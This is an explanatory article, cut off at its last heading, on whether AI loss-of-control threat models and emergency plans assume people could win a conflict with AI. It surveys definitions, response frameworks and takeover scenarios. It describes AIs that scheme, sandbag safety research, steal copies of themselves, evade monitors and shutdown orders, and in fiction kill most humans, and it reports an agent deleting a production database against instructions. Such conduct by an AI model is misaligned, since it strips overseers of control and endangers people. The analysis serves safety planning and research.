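# Do AI threat models assume that people could win a conflict with AI, and should they?

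## What would it mean for people to win a conflict with AI?

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means, and against which defences. The term comes from computer security. A bank's threat model might include a thief with a stolen password, the transfers the thief could make, and the checks meant to stop them. Researchers, companies and governments now write threat models in which the danger comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system itself. Such a model might describe a program that pursues goals nobody gave it and copies itself onto outside computers. The defences might include monitoring software, limits on what the program can access, and an off switch.

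Such a model rests on an assumption about the defenders that its author may never write down. Officials who plan to isolate a runaway system and then shut it down assume that both steps will still work when they discover the problem. Some researchers doubt this. They expect that a sufficiently capable system would win before anyone noticed a conflict, or that people will hand over so much to AI that they lose control without any conflict. The dispute affects how governments and companies should spend money on safety, because emergency powers are of little use if people discover the emergency only after it is over.

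### Losing control, strictly and loosely

Much of the recent literature takes its definition of loss of control from Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report defines loss of control as happening when such AIs "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the term covered cases where people had a path but following it would be extremely costly. The 2026 definition includes those cases, even if people eventually regain control.

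"Extremely costly" covers cases where people can stop the system only by doing something like cutting the networks or electricity that hospitals and food supplies depend on. "Impossible" covers cases where no available action would restore control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency framework on this distinction, because a response plan can help in the extremely costly cases, but only earlier work can help in the impossible ones.

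Whether people can undo an outcome is a separate question from how bad it is, and an irreversible outcome need not be fatal. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 makes a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. Gruetzemacher is more pessimistic, and expects the irreversible cases to range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but agrees that they would not always end in extinction.

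"Loss of control" also has a looser sense, which leaves out what it would take to get control back. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, describes it in nearly the same way, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

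This difference began to matter in practice in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) compromised parts of the systems of the AI developer OpenAI, which was training and testing them, and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps, and people eventually stopped the activity. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, use "loss of control" for this and similar events, as many others now do. By the strict definition this event hardly qualifies, since the companies regained control with little effect on society. Under the loose definition, the record shows losses of control followed by recoveries, which looks encouraging, but under the strict one there is almost no record to learn from. The strict definition is still better for asking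 who would win, because it takes into account how much society would lose in regaining control. From here on, "loss of control" has this strict meaning.

### Four points on a timeline

Whether people can recover depends heavily on timing. Four moments matter:

1. The failure begins: a system starts to act outside human control.
2. Somebody notices.
3. People act, and their measures take effect.
4. The point of no return passes. After it people can no longer regain control, whether or not they have noticed.

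The fourth moment closely resembles an idea in older work on catastrophes of every kind. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes a harmful process that gets past every attempt to stop it because it has "enough momentum that there is nothing people can do".

A conflict with AI is winnable if people who act after noticing the failure have a real chance of regaining control, with damage that society can survive. They must therefore notice and act before the point of no return. If people need *D* hours from the start of the failure to detect it and a further *R* hours to react, and the point of no return comes *P* hours after the start, then the conflict is winnable only if *D* + *R* < *P*. People may still lose when this condition holds, because they may choose the wrong measures or find the damage unbearable.

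Suppose an AI agent that maintains software for a shipping firm begins copying itself onto rented servers. After 96 hours, the copies will be on so many machines in so many countries that nobody could find them all. At hour 56, an accountant queries a bill for the servers. Engineers confirm the problem and shut down every copy by hour 62, with 34 hours to spare. But if the firm, its suppliers and two governments needed two days after the accountant's query to agree on who may switch off what, they would act at hour 104, eight hours too late. And if the bill came only at the end of the month, the firm would have lost long before anyone suspected a conflict.

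The second version shows why good detection is not enough. After noticing a problem, people still have to confirm that the alarm is real, find someone with the authority to decide, and carry out the decision. Gruetzemacher lists verification as a separate step between detection and response, and allows that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide what to do, which would make *P* smaller than *R* alone.

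How long *P* lasts depends on how the harm grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest looking at how much damage has been done when people could first react. If the damage is already large, a response can do little. If it is still small, it must still grow, either in a few huge steps or in many moderate ones. Defenders have many chances to interrupt a process that spreads from machine to machine in moderate steps, but they may have one chance or none if the process needs only a single decisive step, such as gaining command of a critical system.

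Floods and epidemics also have points of no return, but an AI system, unlike a flood, might try to make that point come sooner. The abilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as necessary for a loss of control map closely onto the timeline. Hiding from monitors would lengthen *D*, and evading other people's attempts to regain control would lengthen *R* or make the reaction fail outright. Some experts think catastrophe is implausible because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, which assumes that detection and reaction will stay quick enough. Nobody has good figures to test that assumption, and the same report lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence.

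One success does not supply the missing figures either. In its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), the UN panel concludes that stopping the OpenAI agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. That seems right, because a more capable agent could change all three quantities at once.

### Losing with an opponent and losing without one

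The cases so far involve an AI system that acts as an opponent. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may have instructed them to do this, but researchers have paid more attention to cases that nobody intended. In passive loss of control, people lose oversight of AI systems that do not resist them. They delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they come to trust the systems and stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

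Researchers can already measure a small-scale version of the passive mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But a labelling task is very different from a society that cannot overrule its machines, and the experiment does not show whether people would do the same when the stakes were high.

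Losses also differ in speed. Some writers distinguish a "decisive" loss, which is quick and overt, from an "accumulative" one. Barrett and colleagues summarise the accumulative kind as one in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until some trigger is reached and people lose control. They say a loss can take anywhere from an instant to years. Active and passive losses can each be sudden or slow, as these invented cases show.

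| | Sudden | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | A system locks its operators out and spreads to other computers within hours. | A system gives false reports for a year while it gains access to more and more equipment. |
| **Passive** | Automated traders react to one another faster than staff can follow and wreck a market in an afternoon. | A ministry leaves its decisions to AI for ten years, until no official remembers how to make them. |

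Overt conflict is a struggle in which people know that an AI system is acting against them and try to stop it. It belongs in the active row, but it begins only once somebody notices what the system is doing. The system that files false reports for a year is active throughout, but the conflict isn't overt until the reports arouse suspicion, and by then the point of no return may have passed.

The ministry's failure fits the timeline badly because it has no starting date. Each act of delegation was reasonable when officials chose it. Noticing the dependence may also change little, because officials still have to pay pensions next week. In this case, the point of no return would be the day when giving up the AI became more harmful than society could bear. Researchers who write about "gradual disempowerment" have this kind of loss in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only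 active loss of control in its chapter on the subject and discusses some of the passive kind under human autonomy, so people who read only the first of these will come away thinking about opponents.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed three layers of defence against human extinction, divided by when they act. Writers on AI have adapted these layers.

Prevention stops a loss of control from happening, as when a company tests a new model for dangerous behaviour and withholds it after a bad result. Response is action after people notice a failure, such as cutting a data centre off from the network. Resilience is preparation that limits what an AI system can damage or seize, and that lets society survive both the attack and the response. For example, a hospital that keeps generators and paper records can still treat patients when the networks are down.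 The original paper used "resilience" more narrowly, to mean the chance that scattered survivors of a global catastrophe could rebuild. The paper also acknowledges that the boundaries between the layers are not crisp.

Prevention keeps a conflict from starting. Once one has started, a response can work only if people have time to act between noticing the conflict and the point of no return. People build resilience in advance, but it can still affect the conflict in two ways. First, it can delay the point of no return. For example, a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own ends outside human control and resists being stopped, would find it harder to seize a power station that only a person on the site can restart. Gruetzemacher argues that enough hardening of this kind could turn some "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. Second, resilience can help people react faster, because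 leaders who know that hospitals will keep running and people will have food have less reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown.

### How much can people lose and still win?

In the mildest case, winning means that an engineer switches off one system and nobody outside the building hears about it. Such an event falls below the strict threshold for loss of control, though it may be the most common kind of success. In more serious cases, authorities might have to shut down networks across a country and cut off a system's computing power. The most severe measures that Gruetzemacher considers include shutting off electricity and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avert something worse. Loss of power on that scale could directly affect life-support equipment.

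Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a future conflict and still disagree on whether it is winnable, because they differ on how much damage is survivable. One measure is how quickly the damage could be repaired. Gruetzemacher adds that recovery should preserve "continuity of governance" and humanity's freedom to choose among different futures. By that standard, people could still have won after a catastrophe that killed many of them, provided that functioning governments remained and people still decided what happened next. A government that cut the power and stopped the AI, but then collapsed because it could not feed its cities, would not have won.

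A victory also has to last. Cutting networks may contain a hostile system without destroying it, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting such measures too early puts people back where they were before they acted. Unless people can find and remove every copy of the system, they have to choose between keeping the networks down, which does more damage each day, and restoring them without knowing whether any copies remain.

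## Do today's threat models and emergency plans assume that people can fight back?

Most threat models and emergency plans assume that people can fight back, though usually only under certain conditions, and several set aside the cases in which people would have no chance. Any plan for stopping a runaway system can work only if somebody notices the failure in time, the tools for stopping it still work, and the AI is too weak to defeat the people using them. Authors differ a good deal on these conditions, and some don't examine all of them.

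Part of the assumption that people can fight back comes from other fields. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. It draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. In those fields, the authorities can nearly always still do something useful. A government that misses the first hundred cases of an epidemic can still close schools and vaccinate people. Nobody knows whether any useful response would remain if a government missed the first week of a loss of control over AI.

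### Noticing in time

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, are doubtful about detecting a loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they point out that detection falls mostly to developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify an open model with little oversight. Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on which signs would give the best warning. Even if somebody did see a sign, companies and governments have no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. In the timeline, these gaps lengthen both *D*, the time to detection, and *R*, the time to react.

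RAND regards firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and asks developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. It warns that these measures may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. So RAND treats the conflict as winnable if people detect the danger before then. This condition indirectly limits how strong the AI can be, because the plan might not be able to handle a system that could gather resources unnoticed. Many of the recommendations, such as regular exercises, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help people notice or react sooner.

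The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is more confident that warning will come. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to track approaching threats. They distinguish an indicator, meaning a behaviour that would in theory signal trouble, from an indication, meaning documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are:

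- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to behave as intended
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

They report evidence of all seven, drawn from experiments, academic research and real use.

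Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then use the evidence to set a warning level. At Level 1, researchers have seen the behaviours only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. By Level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrections no longer work, and few options for containment remain. The paper's authors want engineers and executives to agree on their responses before a situation reaches these levels. They think a loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, and they expect early detection to allow timely intervention. Their plan is meant for acting before a decisive fight and offers little help at Level 5.

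Several of the scale's indicators are forms of concealment, which observers can record only when it fails. If AI systems became better at deception, observers might record fewer incidents, and the warning level could stay flat while the danger grew. The method should therefore work best on systems that are careless or only moderately capable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the project grew partly out of a working group's question about whether there had been any warning shots, meaning visible but survivable AI failures that could prompt stronger precautions. Anyone who waits for a warning shot is assuming that people will notice the first serious failure and survive it.

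### How strong an AI do the plans allow for?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts failures into three degrees. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "strict" much more broadly, to include costly recoveries. The playbook therefore includes human defeat, but only in its most severe category.

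Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see which degree of loss of control other authors had in mind, and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four ended in extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal, while hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.

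Eight out of twelve is a count of what people have written and is almost no guide to the odds. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any scenario is. They wanted to chart each scenario by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, but the literature gave them so little to go on that they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. An expensive event therefore automatically counts as hard to stop. The chart can't show a failure that does modest damage for years because nobody can end it, or one that does enormous damage in an afternoon and then stops. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and invite others to improve on it.

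Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities would make a loss of control possible, so Stix and colleagues leave open how strong the AI might be in their playbook. They concentrate on what people can decide: where to deploy a system, which resources it can use, and which actions it may take. For instance, an agent that draws up staff rotas for a hospital doesn't need access to the equipment that dispenses drugs. Such limits work only if the system can't get round them, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a highly advanced AI might manipulate people into giving it more access.

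In the long term, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction, so even a complete solution to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend) wouldn't remove the danger. They propose holding this vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. Emergency response is thus one layer of a policy meant to prevent loss of control from starting. They don't promise that people would detect it, either. They call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may find it hard to say when it happened. They leave out human disempowerment because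 it is too uncertain for their method, and so take no position on whether people could reverse a gradual loss of control.

### Who would act, and with what powers?

In Britain, much of the worry is about legal authority. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Whittaker, summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Centre concluded that ministers lack the powers they would need to intervene in a crisis, and that existing protections depend largely on voluntary promises by AI companies. In February 2026 it published *How the UK Government Can Govern the Risk of Loss of Control*, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, which Gruetzemacher describes as a study of gaps in the government's approach to this risk.

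People who call a missing power a gap assume that a government could do something useful with that power. This is a weaker assumption than that people would win a fight, because ministers could use new powers to halt a dangerous model before its release. Officials can use a power to intervene in a crisis only if somebody has recognised the crisis. Missing powers lengthen *R* however strong the AI is, but new powers would help only if the AI left officials time to use them.

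Ministers have committed themselves to even less. The House of Lords Library quotes a speech in which the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned of autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Yet when a parliamentary question in February 2026 raised adding loss-of-control scenarios to the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a question about how departments coordinate their preparations by pointing to research at the government's AI Security Institute. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records both exchanges. A chronic risk is a lasting pressure rather than a single event, so the label suits gradual loss of control fairly well, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone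 could stop a sudden one.

AI companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on an earlier stage. Google DeepMind's, which Stix and colleagues cite, provides for assessing whether models have abilities that could help them "undermine human control". This approach depends on tests being able to reveal the danger, and a company can follow it without taking a view on whether people could stop a system that had already escaped. Gruetzemacher names Google's Frontier Safety Framework alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and asks developers to add plans for managing incidents, including rules for reporting worrying behaviour and automatic ways to contain it. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that the published company frameworks had no common approach to escalating a risk.

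Executives have nonetheless begun preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news site Axios in October that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them. They thought the most likely trigger was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Rogue agents escaping from a company's tests could cause one, as could a person misusing a model that anyone can obtain. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

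These rehearsals assume more than any of the emergency plans do. The power has already gone out, so detecting the problem isn't difficult. The exercises also assume that Congress still works and the companies are still in business, so nobody has to defeat the AI. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws passed afterwards. Curi's report is less reassuring about actual tools. A proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties, but experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, and many capable models can already be downloaded freely. None of this shows that executives believe the worst case is survivable, since a company can plan its lobbying only for a catastrophe that leaves the political system working.

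### What a response would involve

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, gives the most detail on what people would do in a fight. It plans a response only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly. It classes these as adversarial if an AI intentionally undermines human control, and as accidental if the loss of control arises from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them.

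An adversary adapts to what the defenders do, so Gruetzemacher proposes measures that officials can make steadily harsher and keep in place until they have verified that the system is beaten. These measures are modeled on the escalation ladder of nuclear strategy, with a higher level of authority approving each harsher step. Accidental trouble, by contrast, should end once people separate the systems that are feeding it, so a circuit breaker may be enough. This is an automatic cut-off that engineers set up in advance and can quickly reset, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast or shut down nuclear reactors when readings leave the safe range. Governments could install circuit breakers for AI now with little political difficulty, but preparing the harsher measures would require authority at the level of national security.

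Both approaches have three classes, based on how much infrastructure people have to give up. Class 0 disrupts at most a single facility, Class 1 significantly restricts critical infrastructure, and Class 2 shuts much of it down.

| Class | Escalating measures against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, deploy another AI as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off environments, points where a person must approve the next step |
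| **1** | Divide or shut down networks, deny the AI computing power, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| **2** | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The last cell in the table is in tension with Gruetzemacher's warning elsewhere in the paper that circuit breakers are generally poorly suited to Class 2. A false alarm could cut off food, water and medicine for enormous numbers of people.

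All these measures target what an AI would need to operate on a global scale, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Officials should choose a class of measures that would do roughly as much damage as the incident. If cutting off a country's networks for three days would cost $30 billion, they should not do it to stop an incident that will probably cost $2 billion, but they should if the likely alternative is the loss of the government. Gruetzemacher thinks that defenders may not know exactly where the AI is and may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. In a separate paper on countering a rogue AI, RAND judged a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher answers that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, though copies would probably persist.

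People's chances against an adversarial AI depend on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A capable AI that has only just escaped still relies on computers that people can identify, so defenders have a short time to cut it off. A swarm of simpler agents is hard to remove because it occupies so many devices, even though no single agent is formidable. The worst case is a system that is both capable and entrenched, which may control money or physical assets and will have prepared for countermeasures. Gruetzemacher considers using specialised AI to hunt down any copies that survive containment, but calls the idea hypothetical. The surest way to deal with surviving copies would be to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely.

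The framework does not cover detection or verification, although Gruetzemacher calls both crucial. One defence of this omission is that catastrophic events may be easier to detect and confirm than smaller ones, but a catastrophe may be easy to recognise only because it is far advanced. Gruetzemacher also says that a response should still work if detection and verification go badly. That is hard to reconcile with Class 2, which requires extremely high confidence before leaders act, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. Because the framework describes what people could do during *R* but takes *D* as given, it can help officials choose a response but cannot establish whether they would act in time.

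The accidental category has a different problem, because the cases it covers are so unlike each other. A circuit breaker could plausibly stop automated systems that are driving one another out of control. But Gruetzemacher also places gradual disempowerment here, including cases where people can no longer agree to shut the systems off. In the earlier example of the ministry, no measurement would jump suddenly and trip a breaker, and if one did trip, the pensions would stop.

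To turn impossible cases into ones where people could regain control, though with losses, they would list every way an AI could make that recovery impossible, and then change equipment, procedures or laws to block each one. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that robots should stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renews their authorisation, and that power stations should have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. This approach, which draws on other work at RAND, relies on barriers that rest on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not have to outwit a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. An AI that met such barriers would have to fall back on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it.

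This is the boldest assumption about the AI's strength in any of these documents. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems that are secure today would also withstand a superintelligent attacker. The list of routes would also have to be exhaustive, and Gruetzemacher is unsure which organisation could manage the work. A partial list would still have some use, because closing the easy routes leaves an AI with riskier ones, but it would not show that people could now win in the remaining cases.

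### Belief, scope and duty

Some authors plan for a response because they believe it can work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect trouble to build gradually and to be detected early enough for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher is also somewhat optimistic, arguing that enough preparation could plausibly remove an AI's easiest paths to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that nobody else can stop its holder. These are empirical claims, so evidence could overturn them.

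Others cover only the cases where a plan would be useful. Gruetzemacher also does this by leaving the impossible cases out of the response plan. Airline crews practise evacuations even though some crashes leave nobody to evacuate, and the drills are not evidence of which kind of crash is more common. Whether AI planning should be limited in the same way is a separate question.

Emergency agencies assume that people can fight back, because officials responsible for planning a response can't submit a plan stating that nothing will work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In the United States, the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), has urged the federal government to prepare to "manage and contain" significant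 AI incidents. An official may privately expect to lose to a superintelligence and still list emergency contacts, because most emergencies will be less severe.

One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what an author would do if convinced that a superintelligent AI would always win. An author who had believed in victory would have to withdraw the claim. One who had limited the plan's scope could leave it unchanged, and might add a warning about what it doesn't cover. The agency, which has a duty to plan, would keep planning for weaker systems. Readers are mistaken if they treat a limited scope or a duty to plan as a forecast, for instance by taking the playbook's eight bounded scenarios as evidence that people usually recover.

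The emergency plans also reflect a skewed sample of opinion. Gruetzemacher attributes the shortage of work on emergency response partly to a belief that loss of control would be unmanageable, and cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose to a superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with them has little reason to write an emergency plan and a strong reason to work on prevention. Most people who write emergency plans will therefore think a response could succeed, so their agreement is weak evidence that it could.

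## What happens in published takeover scenarios once somebody notices?

Several people who expect humanity to lose a conflict with AI have written takeover scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts, usually with dates, of how AI systems might come to control the world. The writer of a scenario has to decide things that an emergency planner can leave open, such as who first notices that something is wrong, what they can still do about it, and whether it works. In most of the scenarios below, somebody notices, often quite early, but people usually still lose control.

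### One committee, two endings

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking roughly 50 times as fast. Agent-4's goals differ from the ones its developers tried to train into it, and it plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

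OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 may be working against them. It does some of its safety research better when they add random noise to its workings, as if the noise disrupted an effort to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Officials and the company had already agreed in August to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything looked suspicious.

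In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, largely because DeepCent is so close behind. The company applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins over politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. Agent-5 could attempt a coup at this stage, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. After December 2027, people no longer have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2030, a successor that the American and Chinese AIs designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

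The scenario has no overt conflict at any stage. The point of no return comes about three months after researchers notice the problem, and two and a half years before the attack. In between, most diseases become curable and people live on a generous basic income. By 2029 everyone knows that they would lose if the AIs turned on them, but they trust the AIs a little more with each week that passes without trouble.

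In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets the copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in several dozen outside experts. The experts question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. With that evidence, the company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to a weaker model, and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read in English. A committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials keeps control of the American AIs, and may or may not give up its power later. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

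In both endings of AI 2027, people detect the failure in time and have a way to act on it, but they use it in only one. Two committee members changing their minds would be enough to reverse the vote. The slowdown also depends on Agent-4 not resisting.

### When the shutdown comes too late

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, published in early 2026, addresses that last point. Its author worked with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and changed two main assumptions from that scenario. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not "go down without a fight". The US government also reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*.

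This version includes a warning shot, in which an AI from NeuroMorph, one of the rivals, removes a rarely used safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph finds that the AI knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers. Congress puts $1.5 billion into research on understanding and controlling AI, and NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. These measures help the rivals, which later merge, build a more trustworthy system than OpenBrain's. But OpenBrain has the most dangerous AI and shows no sign of slowing down.

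Agent-4 expects that people may try to shut it down, so in early October it lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it. Nobody in America notices the theft. Later that month the government has Agent-4 and the rivals' AI test each other, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4 even though the test results are ambiguous. But the stolen copy has already allied with China's leading AI, and it spreads to small data centres around the world before the Chinese freeze it. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, it ends with another AI enforcing a treaty that allows Agent-4 up to a quarter of the resources in space and the Chinese AI up to half, with people getting a share of the rest.

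In both this story and the slowdown ending, people notice the same AI at about the same time and decide to switch it off. The order works in the slowdown ending but fails in this story because of something Agent-4 did a few weeks earlier. By the time the President signed the order, it may already have been too late.

In a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, the AI went rogue so conspicuously that nobody could miss it, according to one participant. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former officials, responded with the strongest measure they had, which was to shut AI down internationally and unplug the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to compete with it.

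The players largely agreed that the rogue AI would probably find a way to expand its power, by manipulating people, hacking, or some method they hadn't thought of. They concluded this in a discussion at the end of the game and did not play out the defeat, so the exercise is better evidence of how slow a global shutdown would be than of what one hidden AI could do afterwards. The participant is unsure what the players should have done instead. Keeping other AIs running might have helped, but those AIs might have had to be very powerful and free to act without human orders. People could then defeat the rogue AI and still have handed control to the AIs that fought it.

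A shutdown can also hurt people more than the AI. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* describes one such story, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*. An AI named Clippy has compromised a billion devices by the time governments try to lock down the internet. Law-abiding companies go offline, causing an instant global recession, but most individual networks keep running. Some governments call the lockdown an act of war. Dividing and shutting down networks is also one of the main measures in Gruetzemacher's emergency framework, but as the story illustrates, it works only on those who comply or can be physically disconnected.

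### When people misread the attack

In the central story of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, people see a catastrophe but never identify the AI behind it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors overnight to work on mathematical problems. After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that the company's monitors no longer recognise dangerous reasoning. In the morning the engineers, pleased with the results, train the model further on them, unknowingly reinforcing Sable's plans. Within days they release it to corporate customers.

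Sable then steals a copy of itself and runs it on 2,000 processors that nobody is watching. Over about the next five months, it gathers money and human helpers and sabotages rival AI projects. It eventually arranges the release of a virus that causes a mild illness and, about a month later, cancer. The authorities investigate and arrest a researcher, who says an AI suggested the work. The logs show that the researcher's own AI model had repeatedly warned against it.

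The world responds vigorously. Each patient needs a different cure, and Galvanic's smaller public model, which Sable secretly designed, can propose one after studying the patient's genome for an hour. Governments and companies give the model every suitable processor on Earth, and researchers double its speed. A tenth of humanity still dies within six months, and robots running Sable fill the empty jobs. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to improve itself and becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

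People notice the outbreak, cooperate, and devote everything they have to it, which by ordinary standards is a good emergency response. But they don't know who is behind the outbreak, so each step gives their AI opponent more computing power and makes them more dependent on the AI. Reducing *D* and *R* to a few days wouldn't have saved them if they had still detected only a disease. Verifying the alarm would have had to include finding out who was responsible.

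Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) begins similarly but does include a fight. As *What if Agent-4 breaks out* summarises it, an AI called U3 escapes undetected from a company named OpenEye. It tries to provoke a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and China, but the conflict it stirs up doesn't escalate that far. U3 then releases pathogens in 30 major cities in June 2026. It has already vaccinated criminal groups and cults that it can manipulate, and they help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can. As civilisation begins to collapse, U3 offers the other survivors vaccines and disease-resistant crops if they surrender. Some keep resisting, but U3 outlasts them by the end of the year. In this story, open conflict starts after people have already lost most of what they would need to win it.

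### Stories in which people hold out

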